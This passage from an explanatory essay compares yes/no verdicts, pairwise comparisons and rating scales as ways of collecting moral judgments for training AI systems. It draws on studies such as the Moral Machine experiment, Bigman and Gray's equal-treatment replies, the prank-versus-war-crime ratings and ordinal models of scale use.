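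The kinds of reason that people and models favored are better evidence of a difference between them. In one item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll, but every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties, "irrelevant" was people's most common choice (37.9%), while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other reason on these items, and the models cited it much less. Claude and Gemini agreed with the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's pattern of reasons was considerably further from people's.

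The study had five annotators from a broadly Central European background, so it can't establish how people in general reason. A model's stated reasons also may not reveal what produced its answer, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. Reasons still matter because they affect what people say about the next case. Suppose Lena objects to Dana's lie about the wedding speech only because it was disrespectful, and Ruth objects because it was untrue. If the friend had begged everyone for compliments, Lena might drop her objection, but Ruth would still object.

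Ratings would not have revealed these differences. All three annotators could have given the toll-booth excuse the lowest score and still disagreed about what was wrong with it. Besides a rating, Park and colleagues asked annotators whether the picture, the text or both had influenced their judgment. Their answers show where they found the relevant information, but not which moral values they applied to it.

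### The case for verdicts

Many decisions are yes or no. A jury convicts or acquits, and a moderator removes a post or leaves it up. A moderator who has only ratings must choose a cutoff without knowing where the raters would put it, whereas a yes/no question lets them draw the line themselves. In the diary example, the researcher counted any rating below 3 as "wrong". Had she counted only ratings below 2, she would have recorded all 100 people as accepting that someone may read a friend's diary. Ratings also lose information, because two people can give the same rating and mean different verdicts. Ruth and Omar might both rate an act 2, though Ruth means that it was shabby but allowed and Omar means that it was forbidden.

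The yes/no question is especially important if permissibility is a moral category of its own, as deontologists think, rather than a region of a scale. In one ETHICS example, someone is asked to walk a dog. It would be reasonable to refuse because the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not because the neighbors don't walk their dog. Excuses can be better or worse, but the person who asked wants to know whether the other person still has to walk the dog. Norcross would say there is no further fact about whether they have to, though even he could accept the question as part of a useful social practice.

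Yes/no verdicts are also easy to contest. Askell and colleagues put moral acceptability in the same group of tasks as checking whether computer code passes its tests. Nobody can check a moral verdict the way they can rerun those tests, but people can at least argue about it. A critic who sees nothing unacceptable about a garlic lunch can say so, and everyone will understand the dispute. It is harder to explain why it matters whether an action's average rating should be 2.7 or 3.1.

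Finally, verdicts take little effort, and forum users already give them in large numbers for free. This makes verdicts good for measuring disagreement. If half the public thinks an act is wrong, the share who say so in a random sample of 100 people will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With three people, the typical error is about 29 points, and asking them for ratings instead of verdicts doesn't make them more representative. Forum users are not a random sample of the public, so even a large number of their votes can give a biased estimate of public opinion.

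Yes/no labels are not enough when every option is wrong. Suppose a friend goes missing, and the only ways to find her are to read her diary or to publish it and ask strangers for clues. If both acts are labeled "wrong", an AI system trained only on those labels has no basis for choosing between them. All 100 people who labeled the acts could have said that reading the diary was the better choice, and either a rating or a pairwise comparison would have recorded their answer.

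## What do pairwise comparisons lose, and what do they get right?

The main strength of pairwise comparisons is that annotators don't have to use a rating scale the same way. The 100 people who judged the diary could agree that reading it was better than publishing it without agreeing on what a 2 means. Suppose Ruth rates generously and Lena harshly. Ruth would give Dana's lie about the wedding speech a 4 and changing the subject a 5, while Lena would give them a 2 and a 3. Both think changing the subject was better, but annotators rarely rate every item in a large dataset, so a researcher may have only Ruth's rating of the lie and Lena's rating of changing the subject. The lie then scores 4 and changing the subject 3, which reverses the order both women accept. If either had compared the two replies, the researcher would have got the order right.

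Comparisons also partly protect against drift in one person's standards. After reading fifty descriptions of violent crimes, someone may rate a white lie more leniently than she did at the start, but the crimes should affect her judgment of both actions in a comparison about equally.

People don't have to compare every pair of acts, which would soon become impractical. For example, 229 acts form 26,106 pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula and similar ones can place two acts on one scale even if nobody has compared them, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* scores 229 acts from only about 1,713 choices per language model.

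Annotators still need to understand "better" in the same way. If Ruth compares how much harm two lies did and Lena compares how dishonest the lies were, the two annotators can choose differently without any moral disagreement. Even when everyone understands the question the same way, comparisons leave out some things that matter.

### No zero point

Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change any prediction. Pairwise choices therefore can't show whether both options are good, both are wrong, or one is good and the other wrong.

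Suppose 73% of people think giving blood is better than helping a neighbor move, and 73% think helping the neighbor is better than holding a door open. Suppose 73% also think shoplifting is better than picking pockets, and 73% think picking pockets is better than burglary. If we fit scores to each list separately, both lists get 2, 1 and 0. Comparing acts across the lists would show that people think holding a door open is better than shoplifting, but not that they think holding a door open is permissible and shoplifting is wrong.

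A researcher could add a neutral act, such as drinking a glass of water, to the comparisons and treat every act judged worse than it as wrong. This requires her to decide first that the act is neutral, which is a judgment about a single act rather than a comparison. She must also assume that everything worse than neutral is wrong, although being curt with a waiter may be slightly bad and still permissible.

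*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* asked language models which of two people, each described by one act, was morally better. It turned the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system that works much like Bradley–Terry. Every act started at 1000. In standard Elo, each choice raises one rating by as much as it lowers the other, so the average would have stayed at 1000 even if every act had been wrong. Acts involving authority ended with an average of 1019 and those involving sanctity with 972, but neither number shows whether the acts were right or wrong. To pick out virtues and wrongs, the paper used separate intensity labels, which a language model had assigned from −2 (extreme wrong) to +2 (extreme virtue). These scalar ratings in effect supplied the zero point that the Elo ratings lacked. The labeling instructions made the scale absolute, so a minor wrong stayed at −1 even if it was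 the worst act in its batch.

The problem is worse when annotators compare only answers to the same question, as they commonly do when developers train chatbots. We can then add a different constant to the scores for each question without changing any prediction. Suppose someone asks how to poison a neighbor, and both answers give working instructions. An annotator who prefers the shorter one hasn't told us whether the chatbot should have given either. If the shorter answer gets a score of 3 and an answer to a question about gardening gets 1, we can't infer from the annotators' choices that the first answer is better. Including a refusal among the options would help, because annotators could then prefer it to both sets of instructions.

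### Unanimous choices

Nearly everyone would agree that stealing $110 is worse than stealing $100, and that murder is worse than stealing $100. If everyone in a study answers this way, the two pairs produce the same data, though hardly anyone thinks the two differences are equally large.

The Bradley–Terry model can't recover the sizes of the gaps from these votes. If the gap between two scores is 5, the model gives a 51% chance that all 100 people will agree. If the gap is 10, the chance is 99.5%. A larger gap always makes the unanimous vote more probable, so no finite gap fits best. Adding a penalty for large scores gives a finite estimate, but that estimate depends on the penalty and the number of voters, and it is still the same for both pairs.

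Comparisons with other acts can sometimes help show how far apart two acts are. Suppose 73% of people think that B is worse than A, and 73% think that C is worse than B. Each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2. A long chain of such acts could show that theft and murder are far apart. However, this method measures the gap between two acts by how consistently people rank them. People can very consistently rank stealing $110 as worse than stealing $100, even though the moral difference is small.

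The opposite mistake is also possible, because the scores don't distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. If half of a group is sure that a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth, and the other half is sure the doctor should comfort her with a lie, the two acts get equal scores, as they would if everyone were undecided.

Researchers could instead ask how much better one option is, as Tan and colleagues did for praise and blame. This would distinguish murder from the $110 theft. But a person who answers "6 out of 7" is using a scale again, and we would need to know whether her 6 means the same as someone else's.

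### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of forced moral choices comes from a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each session, visitors saw 13 accidents and, for each, chose between the outcome if the car swerved and the outcome if it stayed on course. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of people at risk and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

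Awad and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by averaging over the others. The chance of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the chance of sparing old ones, so when a young group faced an old one, visitors spared the young about three times in four. Visitors also showed weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. These results conflict with guidelines that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features. Awad and colleagues warned of a strong backlash if a car sacrificed children, but they did not conclude that policymakers should follow public opinion.

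Visitors could not say that the car should ignore these features. To test whether this mattered, Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two groups and asked them about one feature at a time. The first group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The second group could also choose to treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

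In the Moral Machine, people showed only a weak preference for saving women, yet 87.7% chose to save them in Bigman and Gray's study. A likely reason is that Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only sex, so even a faint preference was enough to settle the answer. In the Moral Machine, the number of people at risk or their age could easily outweigh that preference. So a large majority in a forced choice may reflect a consideration that people would use only to break a tie, and that most of them don't want to use at all.

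In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and attract fewer people. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. As Awad and colleagues point out, the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording clearly affects how many people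 choose equality, but it doesn't account for the majorities for sex, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after judging the accidents. It had nine sliders, one for each factor, for setting how much that factor should count. The midpoint meant that the car should treat both sides equally. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for sex and fitness was equality, in line with the weak preferences in their choices. The slider settings also matched the strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, the young over the old and people who crossed legally over those who didn't. The sliders and choices clearly differed only on social status, where visitors had favored high-status people in their choices but set the slider to equality.

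The sliders could have nudged users toward confirming their earlier choices, because each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference based on those choices. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern among users who had moved each slider, but even those users had seen the starting position. The two teams agree that most people don't want cars to favor women, the fit or the rich. On age, however, about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while the slider users leaned toward saving the young.

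Awad and colleagues correctly point out that visitors to the original game who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, age would have had no effect on the results. Age would also have had no effect if half the visitors had favored the young and the other half the old. Bigman and Gray's third option separates these two cases.

Forced choices can hide other options besides equality. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 dilemmas with two options and added two more to each. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options had overlooked. Participants chose one of the new options 60.4% of the time when other people had written them and 62.2% when a language model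 had. Random picks would have produced 50%, so the preference for the new options as a group was modest. Still, participants often chose the compromise over either original option, and a dataset with only the original two would have recorded an option they liked less as their view.

### Indifference and conflict

Someone who wants to answer "neither" may not care about the choice, or may care a great deal about both sides. Flanigan and Si built a mathematical model to distinguish these two cases. In the model, a person has views about decision rules, which are fixed procedures for making a certain kind of decision, such as software that decides whom a runaway trolley will hit. The person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting her family. Each priority corresponds to a ranking of all the possible rules and has a weight for how much it matters to her.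 The weights add up to 1.

To judge a single case, we compare a rule that chooses the first option in that case with a rule that chooses the second. We measure how much better one ranks than the other under each priority, and multiply the difference by the priority's weight. The sum of the weighted differences favoring the first option is called s+, and the sum of those favoring the second is called s−.

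Flanigan and Si then calculate the sum, s+ + s−, which measures how much is at stake for the person, and the difference, s+ − s−, which measures how clearly one side wins. If the sum is below a threshold, she is indifferent. If the sum is high enough but the difference is too small a fraction of it, she is in conflict. Otherwise, she prefers the side with more support.

They illustrate conflict with a trolley that will hit either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The numbers that follow are ours. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 0.5 to saving more people, 0.4 to protecting her family and 0.1 to not wasting food, and that each priority favors its side with a full strength of 1. We set both thresholds at 0.25, so she is indifferent if the sum is below 0.25 and in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter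 of the sum.

| What to save (first or second option) | s+ | s− | Sum | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Preference |
| 1,000 strangers or her mother | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Conflict |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifference |

With her mother on the track, Ruth would need a difference of at least 0.225 (a quarter of 0.9) to have a clear preference, but the difference is only 0.1. Omar might give 0.7 to saving more people and 0.2 to his family. His sum is also 0.9, but the difference is 0.5, so he would save the strangers without conflict, at least in the model's sense.

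The difference is 0.1 both for Ruth's mother and for the sandwich, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, ignoring the sums of 0.9 and 0.1. If we multiply the difference by 10 to set the amount of randomness, as Flanigan and Si do in their simulations, the model predicts a 73% chance that Ruth will save the strangers and the same chance that she will save the sandwich. Flanigan and Si prove that models like Bradley–Terry are the special case in which both thresholds are zero, so that nobody is indifferent or in conflict, and in which any single priority is enough to judge every case.

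People do seem to feel this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live 10 more years and a patient without dependents who would live 20 more. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs on at least two of the three choices. The signs included hedging and going back and forth, which people also do on the way to a firm decision, so these counts may be too high. But Flanigan and Si also cite an experiment on kidney allocation in which participants often chose an "undecided" answer when it was offered.

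The model has limits as a description of conflict. It adds up priorities in the same units, so conflict depends on how close the two totals are. As Flanigan and Si acknowledge, a person who believes that nothing could justify abandoning her mother doesn't fit the model well. The model also treats conflict as a state of the person choosing, whereas philosophers propose parity as a relation between the options themselves.

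### Simulated answers

Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. Each simulated person compared candidates for some benefit, giving a fixed weight to each of the candidates' five features. A learning program tried to work out these weights from the answers, which it assumed followed the Bradley–Terry model, and chose its questions to be as informative as possible. They repeated this for 40 random sets of weights.

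When the simulated people were indifferent or in conflict, some tossed a coin, some followed the most important feature that clearly favored one candidate, and some chose the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates of the weights were then off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were much better on average, losing 0.5% of the value typically at stake when people had tossed coins, 1.1% when they had followed one feature and 2.6% when they had favored candidates like themselves. But in the worst single case, the losses were 21%, 17% and 39%, respectively, of the most that any decision could have at stake. Forcing people to answer therefore did little harm to typical decisions, but it made the weights a poor description of what the simulated people valued.

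In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were indifferent or in conflict, and the program used these answers. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights (possible range 0 to 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for people who always gave a definite answer in exactly the way Bradley–Terry assumes. When the program discarded the undecided answers, as researchers might do to clean their data, the error was 0.34.

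Undecided answers can be this useful because they narrow down the weights on both sides. If Ruth chooses the strangers over her mother, we learn only that saving more people probably matters more to her than protecting her family. If she says she is in conflict, and the threshold is 0.25, we learn that neither priority has more than about 1.7 times the weight of the other. In the simulations, a single "undecided" answer covering both indifference and conflict worked almost as well as two separate ones. The distinction may still matter to someone acting on Ruth's answers, since she would hardly mind if software chose for her when she is indifferent, as she is between the sandwich and the bag.

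These results depend on simulated people who recognize their own indecision and report it honestly, apart from some random error. Real people might answer "undecided" to avoid thinking. The program also chose which questions to ask, and Flanigan and Si expect the benefit could be smaller with questions picked at random. When the thresholds were so high that the simulated people were undecided about almost everything, the idealized forced answers did better.

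### Priorities about a whole rule

An "undecided" option doesn't help with priorities that concern many cases together. Suppose a food bank has two parcels to divide between Omar's sister and his neighbor, and its software asks Omar about one parcel at a time. Omar wants a proportional distribution, which for him means one parcel each. When the software asks who should get the first parcel, this priority gives no answer, because the first parcel should go to whoever doesn't get the second. The two possibilities for the second parcel support opposite answers equally strongly, so they cancel out. The same happens when the software asks about the second parcel.

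Now suppose Omar also slightly favors his sister, with a weight of 0.01 against 0.99 for equal shares. Since his main priority cancels out, he chooses his sister both times, and a program that assumes Bradley–Terry would assign her both parcels. Suppose an equal split scores 1 for proportionality and any other split scores 0, while the score for favoring his sister is the share of parcels she gets. Omar would then value the equal split at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995, and giving her both parcels at 0.01. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every case, no method can recover its weight from comparisons between single cases, however many there are.

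A priority that doesn't cancel exactly can be misleading. Suppose Omar thinks his sister should get 55% of the parcels and the neighbor 45%, and he judges each split by adding the squares of its distances from these targets, with a smaller total being better. If the neighbor gets the second parcel, giving his sister the first improves the total by 0.60. If his sister gets the second, giving the neighbor the first improves it by 0.40. When Omar weighs both possibilities equally, he chooses his sister for each parcel, and the program again gives her everything, although an equal split is much closer to what he wants.

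Both examples assume that Omar treats each question separately. But he might give the second parcel to the neighbor because he remembers giving the first to his sister. A program that assumes the Bradley–Terry model would then treat his answers as inconsistent or indifferent, even though he followed his priority exactly.

Equal treatment, which most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, is another priority of this kind. If a car spares a woman rather than a man in one accident, it may still be treating the sexes equally, depending on what it would do if the two changed places. Bigman and Gray therefore also asked 993 people to choose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, and one that also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. This was also a forced pairwise comparison,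 but people could express a view about equal treatment because they were comparing whole rules. Ratings of single cases would not have solved Omar's problem, because he can't say how acceptable it is to give his sister the first parcel without knowing who will get the second.

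## What does a number on a moral scale mean?

A rating can supply the zero point and the distances that comparisons leave out, but only if Ruth means the same amount of wrongness by a 2 whatever act she is judging. Before we combine her ratings with Lena's, we also need to know that they mean the same thing by a 2.

People seem to rank moral options fairly reliably, but it is harder to establish how much they prefer one option to another. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested whether people's moral choices are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each of the 28 participants made choices that fit a consistent ranking, as long as the researchers allowed for a fair amount of random error.

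### A prank and a war crime

In an online summary of his research, the cognitive scientist Chituc (2025) argued that "immoral" works like "big" and "small." In his example, someone who says she has a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is larger than the house.

*How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (Chituc, Crockett and Scholl, 2026) reports nine experiments. People judged a cruel prank that humiliated its victim and an internationally recognized war crime that involved murder. On ordinary labeled scales, people who rated only the prank scored it as high as other people scored the war crime, or higher. People who rated both acts scored the war crime as worse.

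Participants who read only about the prank probably compared it with other pranks, and those who read only about the war crime probably compared it with other atrocities. They could then rate each act as very immoral for its kind, even though they probably didn't think that humiliating someone was as bad as murder. But if a developer put both sets of ratings into one dataset, a reward model trained on it would score the two acts as equally bad.

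Annotators usually rate many acts, which gives them more to compare with than these participants had. In Rottman and Young's studies, a larger dose of harm raised ratings about as much whether people rated one version of each act or both. Rating the other acts on the list may have helped people use the scale consistently. The prank result therefore shows a problem that can occur, and the risk is greatest when different annotators rate different kinds of act.

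### Magnitude estimation

Chituc and colleagues got rid of the odd result with magnitude estimation, a method from psychophysics, which studies how strongly people perceive things like light and sound. The researcher names a benchmark, gives it a number and asks people to judge everything else in proportion. If stealing a bicycle counts as 10, an act that seems twice as immoral gets 20, and one that seems a thousand times as immoral gets 10,000. People then judged the war crime to be worse than the prank whether they saw the two acts together or apart. They all used the same benchmark instead of having to pick their own.

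The choice of method also matters in a dispute about moral luck. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk, and one hits a parked car while the other hits a pedestrian. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, note that philosophers and psychologists often assume that people judge the two drivers differently, and test whether this holds for people's considered judgments. The answer may depend on what people are asked to judge. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was chiefly by whether the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not any harm occurred. The answer may also depend on the scale, since Chituc and colleagues used magnitude estimation instead of a labeled scale and reached essentially the opposite conclusion from a recent study of moral luck.

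In *Negligence Judgment Reversals*, a conference poster, Vazquez (2024) compared three ways of asking people to judge negligence. In each pair of cases, one person was more negligent, but the other's negligence had a worse result. Of 206 online workers, some chose between the two people, some rated how severely each should be punished from 1 to 7, and some filled in a missing number that would make both deserve the same punishment. The method used could reverse judgments about who deserved more punishment. If this holds up in larger studies, the format of a question can change how people rank moral cases, as well as how far apart they place them.

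### Moving down from a worse case

Showing people several acts together seems a natural fix if ratings go wrong because people judge acts in isolation, but the direction of the comparison then affects the ratings. *Reluctance to Downplay* (Geiser, Silver and Small, 2025) reports seven experiments with 6,075 adults in the United States, in which people separated two offenses clearly when they started with the milder one, but much less when they started with the worse one.

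In the first experiment, 1,168 participants read about two real cases, one after the other. More than 80 women had accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of violent sexual assault, and five had accused the comedian Louis CK of milder sexual misconduct. Participants rated how much each man should be punished, from 0 (no punishment) to 10 (the death penalty).

| Mean punishment rating | Louis CK first | Weinstein first |
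|---|---|---|
| Louis CK | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| Weinstein | 7.85 | 7.57 |
| Difference between the cases | 2.93 | 2.09 |

Louis CK's case, the milder of the two, got a harsher rating when it came after Weinstein's. Researchers therefore can't correct for context by assuming that a terrible act always makes the next one seem better.

The table also qualifies the prank result. People rated the first case without knowing the second, so their first ratings were made in isolation. The first ratings for the two cases differ by 2.65 points (7.57 − 4.92), more than the gap between the two ratings from people who rated Weinstein first and then Louis CK. Isolated ratings worked well here, perhaps because the cases were of the same kind and "the death penalty" gave everyone the same idea of what a 10 meant.

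Geiser and colleagues think people are reluctant to say that one offense is less bad than another because it could sound like an excuse and reflect badly on their own character. They showed people two offenses side by side and asked some which offender should be punished more and others which should be punished less. In an experiment with 593 participants, 34.8% of answers to the "more" question called for equal punishment, compared with 59.9% of answers to the "less" question. If the worse case had left people too outraged to see the difference, the wording shouldn't have mattered, because both groups saw both cases.

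The size of this gap also depended on the offense. It was 25 percentage points for school shootings and 23 for sexual assault, but only 4 for bar fights and dented cars, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in a preliminary test had rated the first two as much more important to condemn. These results suggest that people use moral ratings partly to show where they stand, so an annotator who gives two serious crimes the same rating may still know that one is worse.

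The same 593 people also compared the wrongness of the offenses, which included kidnapping two or four children and killing one or three people. They called the two acts equally wrong 77.1% of the time when asked which was more wrong, and 85.3% when asked which was less wrong. Many of them must have wanted a harsher punishment for an act they considered no more wrong. This fits Malle's view that questions about wrongness and punishment elicit different kinds of judgment, and it suggests that a wrongness scale may miss some differences in severity.

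### Averages and the ends of the scale

In another of Geiser and colleagues' experiments, 585 people judged pairs of crimes, such as robbing one shop or several. For each crime, they set a prison sentence in years and rated the deserved punishment from 1 to 11. People who saw the milder crime first gave both crimes the same sentence 23.4% of the time, but the same rating 50% of the time. Most first ratings were in the upper half of the scale, which left little room to go higher.

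This crowding at the ends of a scale can produce false results when researchers compare averages. Suppose that, on an unlimited scale, tripping a stranger would score 1 by accident and 5 on purpose, while poisoning a stranger would score 4 by accident and 8 on purpose. Intent adds 4 points in both cases. If the scale stops at 6, the deliberate poisoning gets a 6, and intent appears to add only 2. A researcher who trusted the averages would conclude that intent matters half as much for poisoning as for tripping.

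One dispute in psychology depends on a difference of this kind. Several studies had found that people excuse accidents less readily when an act is impure than when it is harmful. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020) tested this with 237 people and 14 pairs of impure and harmful acts that were otherwise similar, such as farting in a full elevator and pressing all its buttons just before getting out. On a seven-point scale, intent changed ratings of the harmful acts by 0.51 points more than ratings of the impure acts. But the p-value was 0.079, so a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if there were no real difference. That is above the usual limit of 5%, and Kupfer and colleagues reported that intent mattered equally for both kinds of act.

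Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, reanalyzed these data. They found that the answers bunched at 0 and 6, and that the original analysis had treated the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. They replaced it with an ordinal model, which makes no such assumption. It supposes that people have an underlying sense of how wrong an act is, and that a series of cutoffs divides this into the available answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a rating of k or lower is:

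P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(c_k − m)

Here m is the typical underlying wrongness of the act, c_k is the cutoff just above answer k, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn a distance into a probability. Suppose the cutoff for the top rating is 1. An act with m = 1 then gets the top rating 50% of the time, one with m = 2 gets it 84% of the time, and one with m = 3 gets it 98% of the time. The model thus accounts for the fact that equal steps in wrongness have smaller and smaller effects on the ratings near the end of the scale. It estimates the cutoffs from the data, so they can be unevenly spaced.

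With the ordinal model, the p-value for the 2020 data fell to 0.04, which turned a null result into a statistically significant one. The evidence for a difference is still weak, because Sweetman and McManus hadn't registered the ordinal analysis in advance, and the data fit a real difference only 1.9 times better than no difference, a ratio they count as indecisive.

They also ran a new experiment with 70 pairs of acts and analyzed the answers of 226 people. The ordinary analysis, which assumes equal steps, was enough to find a difference of 0.49 points (p < 0.001), almost the same size as in 2020. The earlier study had missed it mainly because, with 14 pairs, it had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect. The ordinal model fit the new data better and strengthened the result, but the larger number of acts mattered more.

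Averages of ratings are most likely to mislead when many answers fall at the ends of the scale, as they probably will in a moral dataset that includes both murder and holding doors open.

### When people use the scale differently

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues propose a way to correct for differences in how people answer survey questions about their lives. According to The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, their framework separates where a person centers the scale (the "shifter") from how much of the scale the person uses (the "stretcher"). If Lena's ratings are all a point lower than Ruth's, the two differ in the shifter. If Omar uses only 2 to 4 while Ruth uses everything from 1 to 5, they differ in the stretcher.

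People who use the ends of the scale have more influence on averages. Suppose Omar and Lena both think one act is clearly better than another, but rate them 4 and 2 because they save 5 and 1 for extreme cases. Ruth has the opposite view and rates them 1 and 5. Both acts then have a mean of 3, so Ruth's opinion has canceled out two others. Rescaling each person's ratings before averaging would put the majority's favorite ahead. But Ruth may have used the extremes because she cares more, in which case rescaling would erase a real difference in how strongly people feel.

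In a study by Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies decision-making and makes online tools for it, people's ratings of most scenarios ranged from perfectly acceptable to maximally immoral. Differences in how people use the scale could explain some of this spread, but hardly a gap between the two ends. Someone who calls an act perfectly acceptable disagrees with someone who calls it maximally immoral, however each of them uses the numbers in between. A gap between a 2 and a 3 is much weaker evidence of disagreement.

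Comparisons between groups have the same weakness, which Chituc and Scholl (2025) studied for anger in *The El Greco Fallacy, this Time with Feeling*. The title refers to the mistaken theory that El Greco painted elongated figures because faulty eyesight stretched what he saw. His canvas would have looked stretched too, so the two effects would have canceled out. Similarly, if women felt all anger more intensely than men, they would presumably also have a more intense feeling in mind when they read "extremely angry", and the two differences would cancel out in their ratings. In four experiments, women reported more intense anger than men on labeled scales, but the difference disappeared on a scale designed to compare intensity between groups. When one country's average moral ratings are harsher than another's, its people may likewise condemn the acts more strongly, or they may just have a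 lower threshold for calling something "extremely wrong".

### The middle of the scale

The midpoint means different things on different moral scales. On Park and colleagues' scale, which runs from unacceptable to acceptable, the midpoint of 3 is the border between the two. Sweetman and McManus's scale runs from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 6 ("extremely wrong"), so an act at the midpoint is wrong, and kind acts and neutral acts both get a 0. If a developer merged two such datasets by lining up their endpoints, acts one group considered borderline would get the same score as acts the other group considered moderately wrong.

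Even on a single scale, an annotator may choose the midpoint because she finds the act morally neutral, like wearing odd socks, because she is torn or unsure, or because she has lost interest. An AI system trained on these ratings could treat an act that annotators are torn about, such as lying to a dying patient, as morally neutral.

An average at the midpoint can also hide a split. In Sweetman and McManus's experiment, the mean wrongness rating was just above 3, but many answers were 0 or 6. The split was partly by design, since half of the versions described accidents and half deliberate acts.

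Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by adding separate answers for "morally neutral", "torn" and "not enough information", or by asking how confident people are as well as how wrong they think the act is. Either change makes judgments slower and more expensive to collect, and means giving up the idea that a single number can represent the whole judgment.

### Fixing the scale in place

Most of the other remedies give people something to compare with. A simple one is to attach examples to the numbers. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, 151 undergraduates rated wrongness on a scale from 0 to 100 marked with six crimes, using values from a national survey of crime severity. The crimes included a noise disturbance at 1, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that kills 20 people at 70. Even a student who had to rate only a prank would have seen that the scale also covered much worse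 acts.

Such examples also build a moral view into the scale. On this scale, killing 20 people with a bomb is twice as bad as killing one with a knife. Someone who thinks the bombing is 20 times as bad can't say so without ignoring one of the examples. The scale makes answers more uniform, but some of that uniformity comes from the people who chose the examples.

Magnitude estimation needs only one benchmark and has no upper limit, so it avoids this problem. It still requires people to agree about the benchmark. If Omar thinks that stealing a bicycle is trivial and Lena thinks it is serious, they will give very different numbers to a murder that horrifies them equally. People must also be able to say how many times worse one act is than another, which assumes that such ratios exist. Open-ended answers can also be extreme. When Geiser and colleagues let participants write in any prison sentence,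 one wrote 100,000,000 years. The researchers excluded the highest 5% of sentences from their analysis of the differences in years, but doing the same in a study of moral opinion may discard the answers of the people with the strongest convictions.

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases that everyone rates along with the act in question. Suppose Ruth gives keeping a library book a week too long a 4 and pocketing a waiter's tip a 2, while Lena gives them a 3 and a 1. Ruth gives Dana's lie about the wedding speech a 3, and Lena gives it a 2. Both have placed the lie between the book and the tip, so a researcher can treat their answers as equivalent.

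The correction assumes that Ruth and Lena see the fixed cases the same way and differ only in how they use numbers. This is reasonable when a health survey describes a man who can't climb stairs. It is much riskier in ethics, because Lena may really think that pocketing the tip is worse than Ruth does. The researcher would then mistake a moral disagreement for a difference in scale use and remove it from the data. Calibrating people with a neutral task, such as rating how dark a gray square is, avoids this mistake, but people may not use a scale for lies the way they use one for gray squares.

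All of these remedies bring comparison back into rating. A student who gives an act 40 on the scale with six crimes has judged it somewhat worse than a fatal stabbing, and the vignette correction keeps only the act's place among the fixed cases. Showing acts side by side does this most, and in that format Geiser and colleagues found that "more" and "less" produce different answers. Researchers can randomize the order and wording, which balances the effect across people but doesn't remove it from any one person's answers. Ratings against fixed cases still have an advantage over ordinary pairwise choices, because everyone judges against the same acts. If one of those acts is plainly permissible, the ratings also come closer to having a zero point.

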